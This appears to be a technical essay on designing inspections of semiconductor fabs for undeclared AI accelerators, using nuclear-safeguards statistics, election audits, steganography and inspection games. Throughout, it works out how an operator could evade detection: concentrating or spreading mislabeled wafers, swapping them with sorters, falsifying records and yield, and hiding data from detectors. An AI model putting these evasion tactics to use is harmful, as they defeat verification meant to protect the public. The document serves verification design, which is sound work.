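Testing whole lots is convenient because wafers travel around a fab in sealed carriers that usually hold one lot, and an inspector who has a carrier opened may as well test every wafer in it. A simple random sample of 200 wafers would come from about 159 lots on average, while 200 wafers tested as whole lots would come from only eight.

This convenience is very expensive if the operator has filled four lots with mislabeled wafers. The inspectors miss the violation whenever those four lots are among the 392 they don't test, which has probability

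392/400 × 391/399 × 390/398 × 389/397 = 0.922

The detection probability is therefore about 8 percent. If the operator instead puts one mislabeled wafer in each of 100 lots, the inspectors miss the violation only if all eight lots they test are among the 300 clean ones. This happens with probability 300/400 × 299/399 × ... × 293/393, or 0.098, so they detect the violation about 90 percent of the time. An operator that expects whole-lot testing will therefore concentrate its mislabeled wafers in a few lots.

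The inspectors could instead choose 200 lots at random and test one randomly chosen wafer from each. Against four full lots, any test in one of them finds a mislabeled wafer. The violation escapes only if all four are among the 200 lots that the inspectors skip:

200/400 × 199/399 × 198/398 × 197/397 = 0.062

If the operator fills four lots with the 100 mislabeled wafers, the detection probability is about 94 percent. If the operator instead puts one in each of 100 lots, the inspectors have a 1/2 chance of choosing any given lot and a 1/25 chance of then picking the mislabeled wafer in it, so each mislabeled wafer escapes with probability 49/50. The probability that all 100 escape is about (49/50)^100, or 0.133, and falls to 0.132 after allowing for the fact that the inspectors choose exactly 200 lots. The detection probability is then about 87 percent, so the operator does better by spreading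 the wafers.

The same calculations work for placements in between. Each row below has 100 mislabeled wafers, and each plan uses 200 tests:

| Lots with mislabeled wafers | Mislabeled wafers in each | Simple random sampling | 8 whole lots | One wafer from each of 200 lots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25 | 86.9% | 7.8% | 93.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 86.9% | 18.5% | 89.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 86.9% | 33.9% | 87.9% |
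| 50 | 2 | 86.9% | 66.0% | 87.1% |
| 100 | 1 | 86.9% | 90.2% | 86.8% |

In every cell the inspectors test each wafer with probability 2 percent, so on average they test two mislabeled wafers. The detection probabilities differ because those two can be spread across many inspections or concentrated in a few. If the operator has filled four lots with mislabeled wafers and the inspectors test whole lots, they usually find nothing and occasionally find 25 mislabeled wafers at once. One is enough to prove the violation, so the other 24 tests are wasted. Inspectors avoid this kind of waste if they take only one wafer from any lot.

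The operator's choice depends on how quickly a lot's risk of exposure grows with the number of mislabeled wafers in it. Under all three plans, a lot with one mislabeled wafer has a 2 percent chance of exposing the violation. Twenty-five such lots together have about a 40 percent chance (1 − 0.98^25 = 0.397). Putting all 25 mislabeled wafers in one lot is therefore safer for the operator if that lot's chance of exposure is below 40 percent. With whole-lot testing it is 2 percent, the same as for a lot with a single mislabeled wafer. With one test in each of 200 lots it is 50 percent. With simple random sampling it is 40 percent, so the operator is indifferent.

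More generally, let p(w) be the probability that the inspection exposes a lot containing w mislabeled wafers. Putting w of them in one lot is better for the operator than using w separate lots when

p(w) < 1 − (1 − p(1))^w

and worse when the inequality runs the other way. This treats the lots' chances of exposure as independent, which is nearly true when there are 400 of them. It isn't enough to ask whether a fuller lot is riskier, because that is true under simple random sampling too. The risk has to rise fast enough to cancel the advantage of having fewer lots to expose.

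Inspectors who test whole lots would have to test 159 of them, or 3,975 wafers, to get the same protection as a simple random sample of 200 wafers. That random sample also reaches 159 lots on average. The numbers match because, when the operator mislabels every wafer in a lot, a second test in the same lot adds nothing, so detection depends only on how many lots the inspectors sample.

Election auditors face a similar problem when they recount the paper ballots from a sample of precincts and compare them with the electronic totals. Aslam, Popa and Rivest, in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, assume that a cheat knows how the auditors choose precincts and wants to change the result with the smallest chance of detection. The natural plan of altering every vote in a few precincts would look suspicious, so they adopt an earlier suggestion that a cheat might not dare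 to switch more than 20 percent of the votes in any one precinct. Under this limit, the cheat has to spread the fraud across more precincts. Verified Voting's *Efficient Auditing of Election Results* describes whole-precinct counts as the most common kind of manual audit and reports on a meeting about making audits more effective by using smaller batches, down to single ballots.

With a limit of 20 percent, a lot in the illustrative fab could contain at most five mislabeled wafers. The operator would then need 20 lots, and whole-lot testing would detect the violation about 34 percent of the time instead of 8 percent. But a fab probably has no such limit. A lot containing two kinds of wafer would tend to look suspicious there, because everyone expects all 25 wafers in a lot to be identical.

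### What each placement costs in a fab

An accelerator needs its own set of masks, one for each layer. Masks are the patterned plates through which a lithography machine exposes a wafer. According to *On Scheduling a Photolithography Process Containing Cluster Tools* (2017), a wafer normally goes through lithography 20 to 30 times, and the most advanced chips need more. The violator has to obtain a full set of masks whether it makes one accelerator wafer or a hundred, and the number of exposures depends only on how many wafers it makes. Neither the price of the masks nor the number of exposures therefore gives it a reason to prefer few lots or many.

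Placement does affect how often the lithography machines have to change masks. With 25 layers and one accelerator wafer in each of 100 phone-processor lots, the machines would have to load an accelerator mask 2,500 times, interrupting a lot each time. If the same 100 wafers filled four lots, the machines would load an accelerator mask only 100 times and wouldn't interrupt any lots. Lithography machines are usually among the most expensive and heavily used in a fab, so the lost time would be costly.

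The rest of the process may be easier to share. *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026) notes that products made with the same technology follow similar routes through a fab, while routes for different technologies have less in common. Accelerators and phone processors of the same generation could therefore go through many of the same machines, though some steps would probably need different settings because the patterns differ. Mixing accelerators into lots of an older product would be much harder because the wafers would repeatedly need to go to different machines.

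Fabs can process wafers in the same lot differently. *Advanced MES Capabilities for Semiconductor Front-End Manufacturing* (Cortez, 2024) describes the manufacturing execution system, the software that directs the machines and records what they do, and gives an example of an experiment on a 25-wafer lot. Six wafers go through one exposure with a different mask while the other 19 follow the standard process. At other steps, ten wafers get a different recipe (the instructions for a machine), and two leave for another sequence of steps and rejoin the lot later. A violator that wanted to make one accelerator wafer in a lot of phone processors could use the same functions.

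Splitting lots is also routine. Wang, Ho and colleagues (2002), engineers at TSMC, explain in *Sorter Automatic Operations in A 300mm Fab* that a carrier can hold several lots and that machines can apply different recipes to wafers within it. They estimated that sorting and merging wafers took 20 to 30 percent of a fab's daily labor, which was their reason for automating the work. Chan, Lo and Pan (2008) write in *Multiple lot in one FOUP(MLiF) control and management in the 300mm Fab* that about 5 to 10 percent of work in progress is in lots of fewer than 25 wafers, mainly because of machine trouble and experiments. In a fab with 10,000 wafers in progress, that would be 500 to 1,000 wafers, so a few more irregular lots might not stand out.

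A hundred more probably would. Chan and colleagues say that small lots are slow and expensive to produce. *Semiconductor Fabs II* (2025), a guide by someone who has worked in a few older fabs, shows how delays add up: an extra 30 minutes at each of 300 steps lengthens production by more than six days. If a quarter of the illustrative fab's lots were interrupted at every layer, its customers might notice the late deliveries before the inspectors noticed anything.

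Spreading the mislabeled wafers across many lots also makes the records harder to falsify. Cortez recommends that the software log which masks each lot used, how many times each mask has made an exposure, and the full history of every wafer in an experiment. An operator controls its own software and can falsify all these records, but they have to agree with one another. For four full lots, it might be enough to register the accelerator masks under the name of a phone processor. The later records would then look like those of any other lot. For 100 mixed lots, the operator would have to explain or erase an unusual split in each one.

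A violator could avoid most of these drawbacks by spreading the wafers after making them. *Multiproduct Lot Merging–Splitting Algorithms for Semiconductor Wafer Fabrication* (Bang, Kim and Choi, 2012) studies a legitimate form of regrouping, in which a fab merges lots that need identical processing for several steps and then splits them again. The violator could run its accelerator wafers through the fab in four full lots, then use a sorter (a machine that moves wafers between carriers) to swap 100 of them for honest wafers from 100 other lots. That would take 100 swaps instead of thousands of mask changes.

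The exchange would leave its own evidence. Wang and colleagues describe a sorter that reads the code on each wafer and puts the lot on hold if the code doesn't match the fab's database, so the operator would have to alter the database too. After the inspection, the operator would also have to collect the 100 wafers again to send them to a packaging plant. Before the exchange, the accelerators would be in four lots, where an inspector who sampled unfinished wafers could find them.

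The number of people who would have to know is harder to estimate, and the technical literature on fabs doesn't address it. Much of the work is automatic, so most employees would never see what was on a wafer. The engineers who check quality are the most likely to notice. Cortez gives the example of a fab that measures one lot in ten of a given product. A machine set up to measure a phone processor would look for features in the wrong places on an accelerator, and someone would probably investigate. Four full lots could have their own measurement settings, known to a small team. If the wafers were mixed into many ordinary lots, the operator would have to deceive or confide in each of the engineers responsible for those lots. The operator could tell them that the odd wafers belonged to an experiment, but an experiment on a quarter of the fab's lots would be hard to explain.

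Nearly all of these factors favor mislabeling full lots. The main exception is late sorting, which makes it practical to spread mislabeled wafers across many lots if the operator can alter its records and knows that inspectors will test only finished wafers.

### How inspectors could use these costs

Simple random sampling gives every placement the same detection probability, so the operator will choose the one that costs least. It will put the mislabeled wafers in full lots if that saves even a little. An inspector that expected this could test one wafer from each of 200 lots, which would raise the detection probability from 87 to 94 percent.

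An operator that expects the inspector to test one wafer per lot might spread its mislabeled wafers over more lots. If it put one in each of 100 lots, the inspector would still detect the cheating with a probability of 86.8 percent, less than a tenth of a percentage point below simple random sampling. Moving from four lots to 100 raises β, the chance of a miss, from 0.062 to 0.132. Since the operator's expected payoff from cheating is (b + d)β − b, spreading the wafers is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 7 percent of b + d.

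The operator may do better with a compromise, such as putting five mislabeled wafers in each of 20 lots, which would lower the detection probability to 88 percent while disturbing only a fifth as many lots. The inspector therefore can't count on the full gain of seven points. Still, testing one wafer per lot looks like the better plan for most inspectors, because the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. Its main drawback is having to open 200 carriers, compared with about 159 for simple random sampling. With 400 tests, the inspector could test a wafer from every lot and be certain of detecting any lot that was entirely mislabeled.

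The inspector still has to choose both the lots and the wafers within them at random. Once it has announced the selection, the inspector also has to prevent the operator from moving wafers between carriers. Otherwise the operator could use a sorter to replace a mislabeled wafer in a selected lot with a correctly labeled one.

Concentrating the tests on suspicious lots is much riskier. *Information weighted sampling for detecting rare items in finite populations* (2013) observes that in security inspections, what inspectors know about an item can help determine its chance of inspection. In a fab, they might single out lots with a history of splits or experiments, where an unusual mask would attract less attention. Suppose 40 of the illustrative fab's lots fit this description. Simple random sampling would put about 20 of the 200 tests there. If the inspectors raised this to 100, they would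 almost certainly find at least one of 100 mislabeled wafers hidden in those lots. But an operator that knew about the change would put the wafers in the other 360 lots, where the detection probability would have fallen to about 67 percent.

A smaller shift can be justified if using the other lots really does cost the operator more. Call the extra cost k. The operator is indifferent between the two groups when

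β(other lots) − β(suspicious lots) = k / (b + d)

If k is 5 percent of b + d, the inspectors should move only about three tests to the suspicious lots, raising the number there from 20 to 23. This raises the detection probability to 91 percent in those lots and lowers it to 86 percent in the others. If the inspectors move more tests than that, the operator will prefer to cheat in the other lots despite the extra cost. The inspectors would need to estimate k to decide how many tests to move, and the operator has an incentive to mislead them about it.

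Even lots that could not have carried accelerators through production need some testing, though inspectors could reasonably test them less often. An operator with a sorter could make accelerators on the advanced line and move them into these lots before the inspection. Suppose half of the illustrative fab's lots used a much older technology, and the inspectors put all 200 tests into the other half. They would detect 100 mislabeled wafers there about 98 percent of the time, but if the operator had moved the wafers into the older lots, the detection probability would be zero.

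Hard-to-reach wafers pose a similar problem. *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game* (2023) considers boxes that take different amounts of time to search, where the searcher never overlooks the object. The hider should choose each box with a probability proportional to its search time, which favors the slow boxes. The searcher should choose the first box to search with the same probabilities. An inspector short of time would be tempted to leave the slow places for last instead.

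In a fab, the slow places would include machines processing wafers when the inspectors arrive. If inspectors sampled only wafers in storage, the operator could try to have its mislabeled wafers in machines during every visit. The inspectors can avoid this by choosing the 200 wafers from the declaration before they go in, then waiting for any that are still being processed.

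## Whole wafers or a few dies on each

The operator of the illustrative fab could make 100 wafers' worth of undeclared accelerators by filling 100 wafers with them, half of each of 200 wafers, or a tenth of each of 1,000. If it uses more wafers, the inspectors are more likely to pick one of them, but each of those wafers looks more like one with no undeclared accelerators. Which effect is stronger depends on how the inspectors test a wafer.

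### Gross, partial and bias defects

Nuclear safeguards classify falsified items by how much material is missing. A gross defect means that all or nearly all of the declared material is missing, a partial defect means that a substantial part is missing, and a bias defect means that only a little is missing. If a fab declared a wafer as phone processors, filling it with accelerators would be a gross defect, and putting accelerators in a third of its positions would be a partial one. A bias defect would be more like a false number in the records, such as reporting 41 working dies on a wafer that has 42.

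The IAEA has different instruments for the three types, and a violator that knows their limits can plan around them. Joyce and colleagues illustrate this with the pond of 2,500 used fuel assemblies that Krieger and colleagues devised. Each assembly has 96 fuel pins, and the violator needs the plutonium from four assemblies, so it must remove 384 pins in all. The inspectors make 100 measurements. In 25 of them they use an instrument that recognizes a single missing pin. In another 65 they use one that notices nothing until about 30 percent of the pins are gone, and in the last 10 they use one that recognizes only a completely empty assembly. These figures give the following detection probabilities:

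| Pins removed from each assembly | Assemblies affected | Measurements that could reveal it | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 384 | 25 | 98% |
| 28 | 14 | 25 | 13% |
| 29 | 14 | 90 | 40% |
| 95 | 5 | 90 | 17% |
| 96 | 4 | 100 | 15% |

The safest plan for the violator is to take 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, which stays just below the 30 percent limit. Taking one more pin from each would triple the detection probability, because 65 more measurements could then reveal the theft. As long as the same instruments can detect the loss, taking more pins from each assembly lowers the risk because fewer assemblies are disturbed. The violator therefore needs to compare only the plans that stop just short of a limit (28 or 95 pins) and the plan that empties assemblies.

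Inspectors can use the same reasoning to divide up their measurements. In a second example, with 2,000 assemblies, they make 97 measurements with the most sensitive instrument, 162 with the intermediate one and 59 with the crudest. With this division, the violator has an almost exactly 50 percent chance of being caught whether it takes 28, 95 or 96 pins from each assembly. It therefore has no reason to prefer one of these options, and the inspectors have not wasted measurements guarding against a strategy it would never use.

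### How the IAEA calculates the worst case

Real instruments rarely have a sharp detection limit. Measurements have some random error, so the chance of detecting a loss rises with its size. Bevill and colleagues describe a four-step procedure that allows for this when finding the violator's best plan.

The first step is to assume that the violator takes the same amount from every item it falsifies. If it needs an amount M in total and falsifies r items, each loses M/r. When each item should contain an amount x, the falsified fraction of each is

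f = M / (xr)

The second step is to apply the three-standard-deviation alarm rule. The standard deviation is δ times the content, so an instrument with δ = 0.15 raises an alarm when the reading is more than 45 percent too low.

The third step is to work out the identification probability. A falsified item really contains (1 − f)x, and the readings follow a normal distribution around that amount. The identification probability is therefore

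q(f) = 1 − Φ( (3δ − f) / ((1 − f)δ) )

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. If the operator has declared too little instead of too much, the alarm is for readings that are too high, and 1 − f becomes 1 + f.

The example of the 500 uranium cylinders shows how quickly q can fall. Each cylinder is declared to hold 60 kilograms, and the violator needs 75. The 15 percent instrument triggers an alarm when it reads less than 33 kilograms. If the violator takes 37.5 kilograms from each of two cylinders, 22.5 kilograms remain in each, and the instrument almost always identifies them. If it takes 25 kilograms from each of three, 35 kilograms remain in each, and the identification probability is 35 percent. If it takes 15 kilograms from each of five, the probability is less than 4 percent. More precise instruments would still identify all five, but the inspectors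 use them on only 19 cylinders.

In the last step, the analyst combines these probabilities with the chance of selecting the falsified items, and repeats the calculation for different values of r. The smallest possible r is M/x, rounded up, and the largest is usually the number of items in the category. The IAEA reports the lowest detection probability found. The detection probability can rise and fall several times as r increases, so analysts usually calculate it for many values of r instead of using a shortcut that might stop at a low point that isn't the lowest.

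### A rule of thumb for small samples

When inspectors test only a small share of the items, a simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer. Let G be the goal quantity measured in whole items, which is 100 wafers in the illustrative fab. A violator that falsifies a fraction f of each item needs r = G/f items. With one type of test, the chance of missing the violation is approximately

P(miss) ≈ (1 − q(f)n/N)^(G/f)

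For small values of n/N, this is close to

P(miss) ≈ exp( −(nG/N) × q(f)/f )

The violator can't change n, G or N, so it does best by choosing the f that minimizes q(f)/f, the probability of identification divided by the falsified fraction. This ratio measures the risk of identification per unit of undeclared production. In the illustrative fab, nG/N is 200 × 100/10,000, or 2, so a ratio of 1 gives a detection probability of about 87 percent.

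Suppose that the inspectors check five randomly chosen dies on each wafer they test, and always recognize an accelerator when they check one. A wafer with a fraction f of accelerators passes only if all five checks miss them, so

q(f) = 1 − (1 − f)^5

In a second case, the inspectors measure a declared quantity with a 10 percent error and use the IAEA's alarm rule. In both cases the operator falsifies the equivalent of 100 whole items among 10,000, and the inspectors test 200:

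| Fraction falsified, f | Items falsified | Five dies checked: q(f)/f | Detection probability | 10% error: q(f)/f | Detection probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1.0 | 87% | 1.0 | 87% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 1.9 | 98% | 2.0 | 98% |
| 0.2 | 500 | 3.4 | 99.9% | 0.53 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 4.1 | over 99.9% | 0.13 | 23% |
| 0.05 | 2,000 | 4.5 | over 99.9% | 0.085 | 16% |

When inspectors check five dies on a wafer, the operator is safest mislabeling whole wafers. If only a tenth of each wafer is accelerators, inspectors find at least one 41 percent of the time, but the operator needs ten times as many wafers for the same output. On a fully mislabeled wafer, the first check proves the violation, so the other four don't raise the chance of detection.

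With the 10 percent measurement error, small falsifications are much safer for the operator. A 5 percent loss is half a standard deviation, and the alarm triggers at three. Halving the contents of each item is the worst plan in the table, because the instrument almost always detects the loss and the operator must falsify twice as many items as it would by emptying them.

The operator also needs enough suitable items to spread the falsification over. Taking 5 percent from each means falsifying 2,000 of the 10,000. If only 500 were suitable, it would have to take at least 20 percent from each, and the detection probability would be 65 percent instead of 16. Making the falsifications as small as possible does not help either, because the ratio rises again below about 4 percent. Measurement error occasionally triggers an alarm however little is missing, and smaller falsifications mean more falsified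 items that could trigger one.

The ratio also explains why it is usually safe to assume that a violator takes the same amount from every item. Suppose it takes different fractions, f₁, f₂ and so on, which add up to G. The chance of detection depends on the sum of the identification probabilities, and each probability equals the fraction taken multiplied by the ratio for that fraction. The sum is therefore at least G times the lowest available ratio. The violator can achieve this minimum by taking the fraction with the lowest ratio from every item. The argument requires all the items to be alike and enough of them to be available, and it ignores rounding.

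Joyce and colleagues tested an unequal plan in the pond with 2,000 assemblies, in which the violator took four pins from each of 21 assemblies and 30 from each of ten. The plan was meant as a compromise between disturbing few assemblies and staying below the 30 percent limit. In their simulation, the detection probability was about 91 percent, compared with 50 percent for any of the three best equal plans.

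### Chip identity and reported yield

Checking which chips are on a wafer is much closer to the first case. An accelerator die is far larger than a phone processor, so a photograph of the whole wafer should reveal even one accelerator. The identification probability would then be 1 for any fraction f, and the ratio would be 1/f. Putting accelerators on a tenth of each wafer would be ten times as risky per accelerator made as filling whole wafers with them.

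The operator still prefers to fill the wafers even if the inspectors don't always recognize an accelerator. If they check five dies and recognize an accelerator only half the time, the ratio is 0.97 for a full wafer and 2.3 for one where a tenth of the dies are accelerators.

Mixed wafers would also be harder to make. The lithography machines would have to use both sets of masks on each wafer at every layer. Even if the operator kept the 1,000 mixed wafers together in 40 lots, the machines would load an accelerator mask about 1,000 times over 25 layers, compared with 100 times for four full lots. It therefore seems reasonable to treat a mislabeled wafer as entirely mislabeled when planning checks of chip identity.

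Wafers sometimes carry a few odd dies for legitimate reasons, such as test circuits, so inspectors might decide to ignore a single unexpected die and raise an alarm only if at least two of their five checks found one. That would undermine the test. The ratio would still be 1 for a full wafer, but it would be 0.81 at f = 0.1 and 0.45 at f = 0.05, so spreading the accelerators would become the safer choice for the operator. An operator who put just one on each of several thousand wafers would never trigger the alarm. Inspectors would do better to require the operator to declare test circuits in advance, and to follow up every die that didn't match the declaration.

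Reported yield is closer to the second case. Suppose the treaty allowed the illustrative fab to make accelerators as long as it declared how many worked. The operator could record some working dies as faulty and keep them. If each die on a 60-die wafer works with probability 0.7, the wafer will have 42 working dies on average, with a standard deviation from chance alone of about 3.5, or 8 percent. An inspector who could only compare the report with the fab's usual yield would have no grounds for questioning a wafer that was one or two dies short.

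A hundred such wafers would contain 4,200 working accelerators. The operator could get the same number by hiding one die from each of 4,200 wafers, less than half of the fab's output. With a 10 percent error and 200 tests, the IAEA's alarm rule would detect this only about 18 percent of the time. The operator would need only a small change to its test results, with no extra masks or unusual lots.

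Overstating scrap is the same violation entered elsewhere in the records. If the operator claims to have destroyed 20 faulty dies when there were only 19, a rough estimate of the scrap won't reveal the difference. An exact count might, but only if the operator had to keep the scrap, and even then the operator could fill the gap with a die that really was faulty.

Better tests would help more than larger samples here. If inspectors could repeat the electrical tests on every die of a sampled wafer before it was cut, they could identify a working die recorded as faulty nearly as easily as an accelerator recorded as a phone processor. Some results would still be open to dispute, because a die may pass or fail depending on the speed and voltage used in the test. The treaty would have to set those limits.

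Such tests would be too slow for every sampled wafer, and nuclear inspectors have the same difficulty with their best instruments. In *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann calculate sample sizes for a series of increasingly accurate measurements on ever smaller samples. An instrument at one level will miss losses smaller than roughly its own standard deviation, so the next level needs enough accurate measurements to cover them. A fab inspectorate could photograph every wafer in its sample to check identity and run full electrical tests on a few to check yield.

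### Adding up the differences

Testing items one at a time wastes some of the information in a set of measurements. If the operator has taken a little from many items, each reading may be too close to the declared value to trigger an alarm, but too many will be slightly low. The inspector can add up the differences between the declared and measured values for the whole sample and raise an alarm if the total is too large. Safeguards statisticians call this total the D-statistic, and the test based on it the D-test.

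In the example with a 10 percent error, the operator takes 1 percent of everything declared. The average of 200 readings has a standard error of only 0.7 percent, so a 1 percent shortfall has a reasonable chance of standing out. For a fair comparison, both tests should raise false alarms equally often. Testing 200 honest items one at a time produces at least one alarm about 24 percent of the time. With the D-test set to the same rate, the chances of an alarm are:

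| What the operator does | Item-by-item tests | D-test |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 5% from each of 2,000 items | 32% | 75% |
| Empties 100 items | 90% | 68% |

The item-by-item tests are nearly useless against the small falsifications because they raise an alarm almost as often when the operator is honest. The D-test is much better at detecting small falsifications but worse at detecting emptied items. One empty item is obvious when the inspector examines it alone, but the D-test adds its shortfall to the errors in 199 other readings, which can hide it.

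Avenhaus, Battenberg and Falkowski (1991), in *Optimal Data Verification Tests*, modeled a game between an operator that reports a set of figures and an inspector that remeasures some of them. They proved that the D-test is optimal if the inspector checks either all the figures or only one. For other sample sizes, they showed that it is optimal when the total falsification is low. But when the inspector checks two figures out of three and the total falsification is high, they found strong numerical evidence that some other test is better. This fits the example above, where the D-test is weak against large falsifications of a few items.

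An inspector can use both tests. *The effectiveness of sampling plans...* examines whether combining them would let the IAEA reach its required detection probability with smaller samples. Krieger and Avenhaus (2019), in *Optimal Tests for Verification Sampling Plans*, also study alternatives to the item-by-item rule. For a fab that declares its yields, using both tests seems sensible, because the inspector already has the measurements and the D-test requires only some arithmetic.

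The main weakness of the D-test is systematic error. Averaging 200 readings reduces random errors, but if the instrument always reads 1 percent low, the total will look the same as if the operator had taken 1 percent. Lu and colleagues assume systematic errors in their main method and treat random errors as the less conservative case. Yield would be especially difficult because a fab's average can change by more than 1 percent for ordinary reasons. The inspector would need to measure the actual dies instead of relying on a forecast.

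### Several product lines

A real fab makes many products, and an operator could put some of its undeclared accelerators in each product line. Nuclear plants likewise store different kinds of material, which the IAEA divides into categories and usually samples separately. It sizes each sample to detect the loss of a significant quantity from that category, but a violator could instead take part of the quantity from one category and the rest from another.

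Bevill and colleagues calculate how much this helps. For each category, they first find the lowest detection probability for every amount the violator might take. They then try different ways of dividing the goal among the categories, multiplying the chances of escaping detection in each. Their example is an enrichment plant that holds cylinders of depleted, natural and enriched uranium. A violator who uses only one category does best with natural uranium, where the detection probability is 13.2 percent. The best combination uses only depleted and enriched uranium and lowers the probability to 11.2 percent, although either category alone would give at least 15.5 percent.

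The gain seems to come mostly from the size of the cylinders. One cylinder of enriched uranium contains four-fifths of what the violator needs. Getting the rest from the same category would mean falsifying at least one more cylinder, and inspectors measure 44 of the 500. The violator does best by emptying almost all of one enriched cylinder, with an 8.8 percent chance of detection, and taking the remainder from depleted uranium, which adds another 2.6 percent.

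In a second example, with four categories of plutonium, the lowest detection probability is 90.8 percent if the violator takes everything from one category and 84.6 percent if it takes from several. The categories are small. One has only 23 items, and the violator would have to falsify at least 20 of them to get everything it needs there. Taking a few items from several categories avoids this. The true minimum may be slightly lower, because the calculation tries only a limited set of amounts and can miss the violator's best plan. *Extension of stratum level stochastic model to compute facility level detection probability* (Annadevula and Aghara, 2022) extends a simulation of one category to a whole plant.

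Mixing would help an operator in the illustrative fab much less. Suppose the fab had two product lines of 5,000 wafers each, and inspectors tested 100 wafers from each line. Putting all 100 mislabeled wafers in one line would give a detection probability of 87.0 percent, and dividing them equally would give 86.9 percent. Each wafer is only a hundredth of the goal quantity, so the operator has no awkward remainder to place, and both lines are large enough that it never has to falsify a large share of either.

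Small product lines are a greater danger. Suppose a fab made ten specialized products, with 90 wafers of each, alongside its main ones. An inspectorate that planned for each line separately might decide that these ten needed no testing, because none could hold 100 mislabeled wafers. An operator could then put ten mislabeled wafers in each, 100 in all, with no chance of being caught. Sampling from all the fab's wafers together avoids this mistake. If inspectors have to sample the lines separately because the products need different tests, they should still calculate the detection probability for the whole fab, as Bevill and colleagues do for a nuclear plant.

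### Hidden messages in pictures

Steganography, the practice of hiding information in ordinary files, involves a similar choice. A sender with many pictures can fill a few with hidden data or hide a little in each, and a warden examines the whole collection for signs of tampering. In *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis*, Ker assumed that the warden had a program that estimates how much hidden data each picture contains, and asked how the sender should respond to different ways of combining the estimates.

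If the warden counts the pictures with positive estimates, the sender should fill as few pictures as possible. Random error gives an untouched picture a positive estimate half the time. Hidden data raises this chance, and the sender wants the smallest rise per unit of data, which is essentially the ratio rule again. The chance levels off as a picture fills up, just as the fifth check adds nothing on a wafer full of accelerators. If the warden averages the estimates instead, it makes no difference how the sender distributes the data.

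A more powerful test compares how likely the whole set of estimates would be with and without hidden data. Against this test, the sender should spread a small message over all the pictures but concentrate a larger one in as few as possible. In the numerical results, the best plan switched directly from one extreme to the other as the message grew. Ker's experiments with 14,000 photographs agreed with the theory for larger messages, but the collection was too small to test the smallest messages.

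This doesn't mean that a violator facing nuclear or chip inspectors should always choose an extreme. Ker left out tests that count the pictures above a chosen threshold, because the resulting game can be intractable. The IAEA's alarm rule uses such a threshold, and in the spent fuel pond the violator's best plan was to remove 28 of the 96 pins. Ker also found that the warden's program could be slightly biased for some kinds of picture, which caused many false positives in the combined tests. The D-test has the same weakness when an instrument always reads a little low.

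*Detector-Informed Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* (Yousfi, Dworetzky and Fridrich, 2021) showed that the earlier assumption that a given amount of hidden data raises the estimate equally in every picture does not hold for modern detectors, which often use neural networks. Some pictures can hold a lot of data with little change in the detector's output, while in others even a little data stands out. The safest plans in the paper therefore filled some pictures almost completely and left most nearly untouched. The sender kept most of this advantage even when the warden used a different detector from the one the sender had planned for.

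The argument for taking an equal fraction from every item depends on the items being alike, and these pictures are not. Product lines in a fab could differ similarly. If one permitted product had dies about the size of an accelerator, a quick look would be less likely to reveal a mislabeled wafer of that product. The operator would do best to fill wafers in that line and not cheat in the others. The inspectors would need a more detailed test for that product, or more tests of it.

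An operator might also make more of the product that is hardest to test. Dworetzky and Fridrich (2024), in *How to Form Bags in Batch Steganography*, studied a sender who can choose which pictures to send. In one of their numerical examples, with at most ten pictures, favoring the difficult ones lowered the detection probability by ten percentage points. But favoring them too strongly made the sender easier to catch, because the warden could see that the collection contained too many of them. A fab has less freedom than this sender, since it normally makes what its customers order. Inspectors could compare its declared output with those orders and, if they found a surplus of the product that is hardest to test, test more of it.

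## All at once or a little each month

An operator that wants 100 mislabeled wafers also has to decide whether to make them all in one month or ten a month for ten months. The safer schedule depends mainly on whether inspectors test a share of everything the fab makes or only the wafers they find there on a few visits.

### Two months and one visit

Dresher's 1962 game deals with occasional visits. It lasts n periods, and the inspector has m inspections, where m is less than n. The operator violates at most once. An inspection catches the violation if and only if both happen in the same period. The operator sees each inspection as it happens and knows how many remain. The inspector scores +1 for catching a violation, −1 for missing one and 0 if there is none, and the operator scores the opposite.

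With two months and one visit, only the first month needs any thought. If the inspector uses the visit then, the operator can violate in the second month without risk. If not, the inspector is certain to come in the second month, so an operator that has waited will comply. The inspector's scores are therefore:

| | Operator violates in month 1 | Operator waits |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits in month 1 | +1 | −1 |
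| Inspector waits | −1 | 0 |

Suppose the inspector visits in the first month with probability p. The inspector's average score is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, if the operator violates at once, and −p if the operator waits. The two scores are equal, at −1/3, when p = 1/3. The same calculation for the operator gives a 1/3 probability of violating in the first month. When both play this way, the operator gets away with a violation with probability 4/9, complies with probability 4/9 and is caught with probability 1/9.

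The operator has an advantage because it can see whether the inspector has already visited. If it couldn't, the inspector could choose either month with equal probability and catch half of all violations, so cheating would gain the operator nothing on average. Avenhaus and Krieger compare the two versions for other penalties. One hidden visit in two months deters any operator that would lose more from being caught than it would gain from succeeding. If the operator can see the visit, no penalty is enough to deter it, because there is always some chance that the inspector will come in the first month and leave the second uninspected. Even if the penalty is ten times the gain, an operator that cheats when the chance arises gains, on average, a twelfth of what a successful violation would bring.

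### More months and more violations

Von Stengel solved a more general game, in which the operator may violate up to k times and each success can bring a different reward. In a series of nuclear thefts, for example, the most valuable might be the one that completes the material for a bomb. The game ends when the inspector catches a violation. The operator keeps its earlier rewards but pays a penalty of b times the reward it was trying to get. Let r₁, r₂ and so on be the rewards in order, and define

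S(n, m) = C(n, 0)b^m + C(n, 1)b^(m−1) + ... + C(n, m)

With n periods and m inspections left, the solution is:

operator's expected gain = [r₁C(n − 1, m) + r₂C(n − 2, m) + ... + r_kC(n − k, m)] / S(n, m)

probability of inspecting now = S(n − 1, m − 1) / S(n, m)

Dresher's game is the case with b = 1 and a single reward of 1. The formulas give the figures below for twelve months. The last column shows what the operator could expect if it had to choose its month without seeing the visits.

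| Visits in the year | Chance of a visit in month 1 | Operator's gain if it sees the visits | Operator's gain if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 15% | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 22% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 41% | 0.18 | 0 |
| 9 | 49% | 0.01 | 0 |

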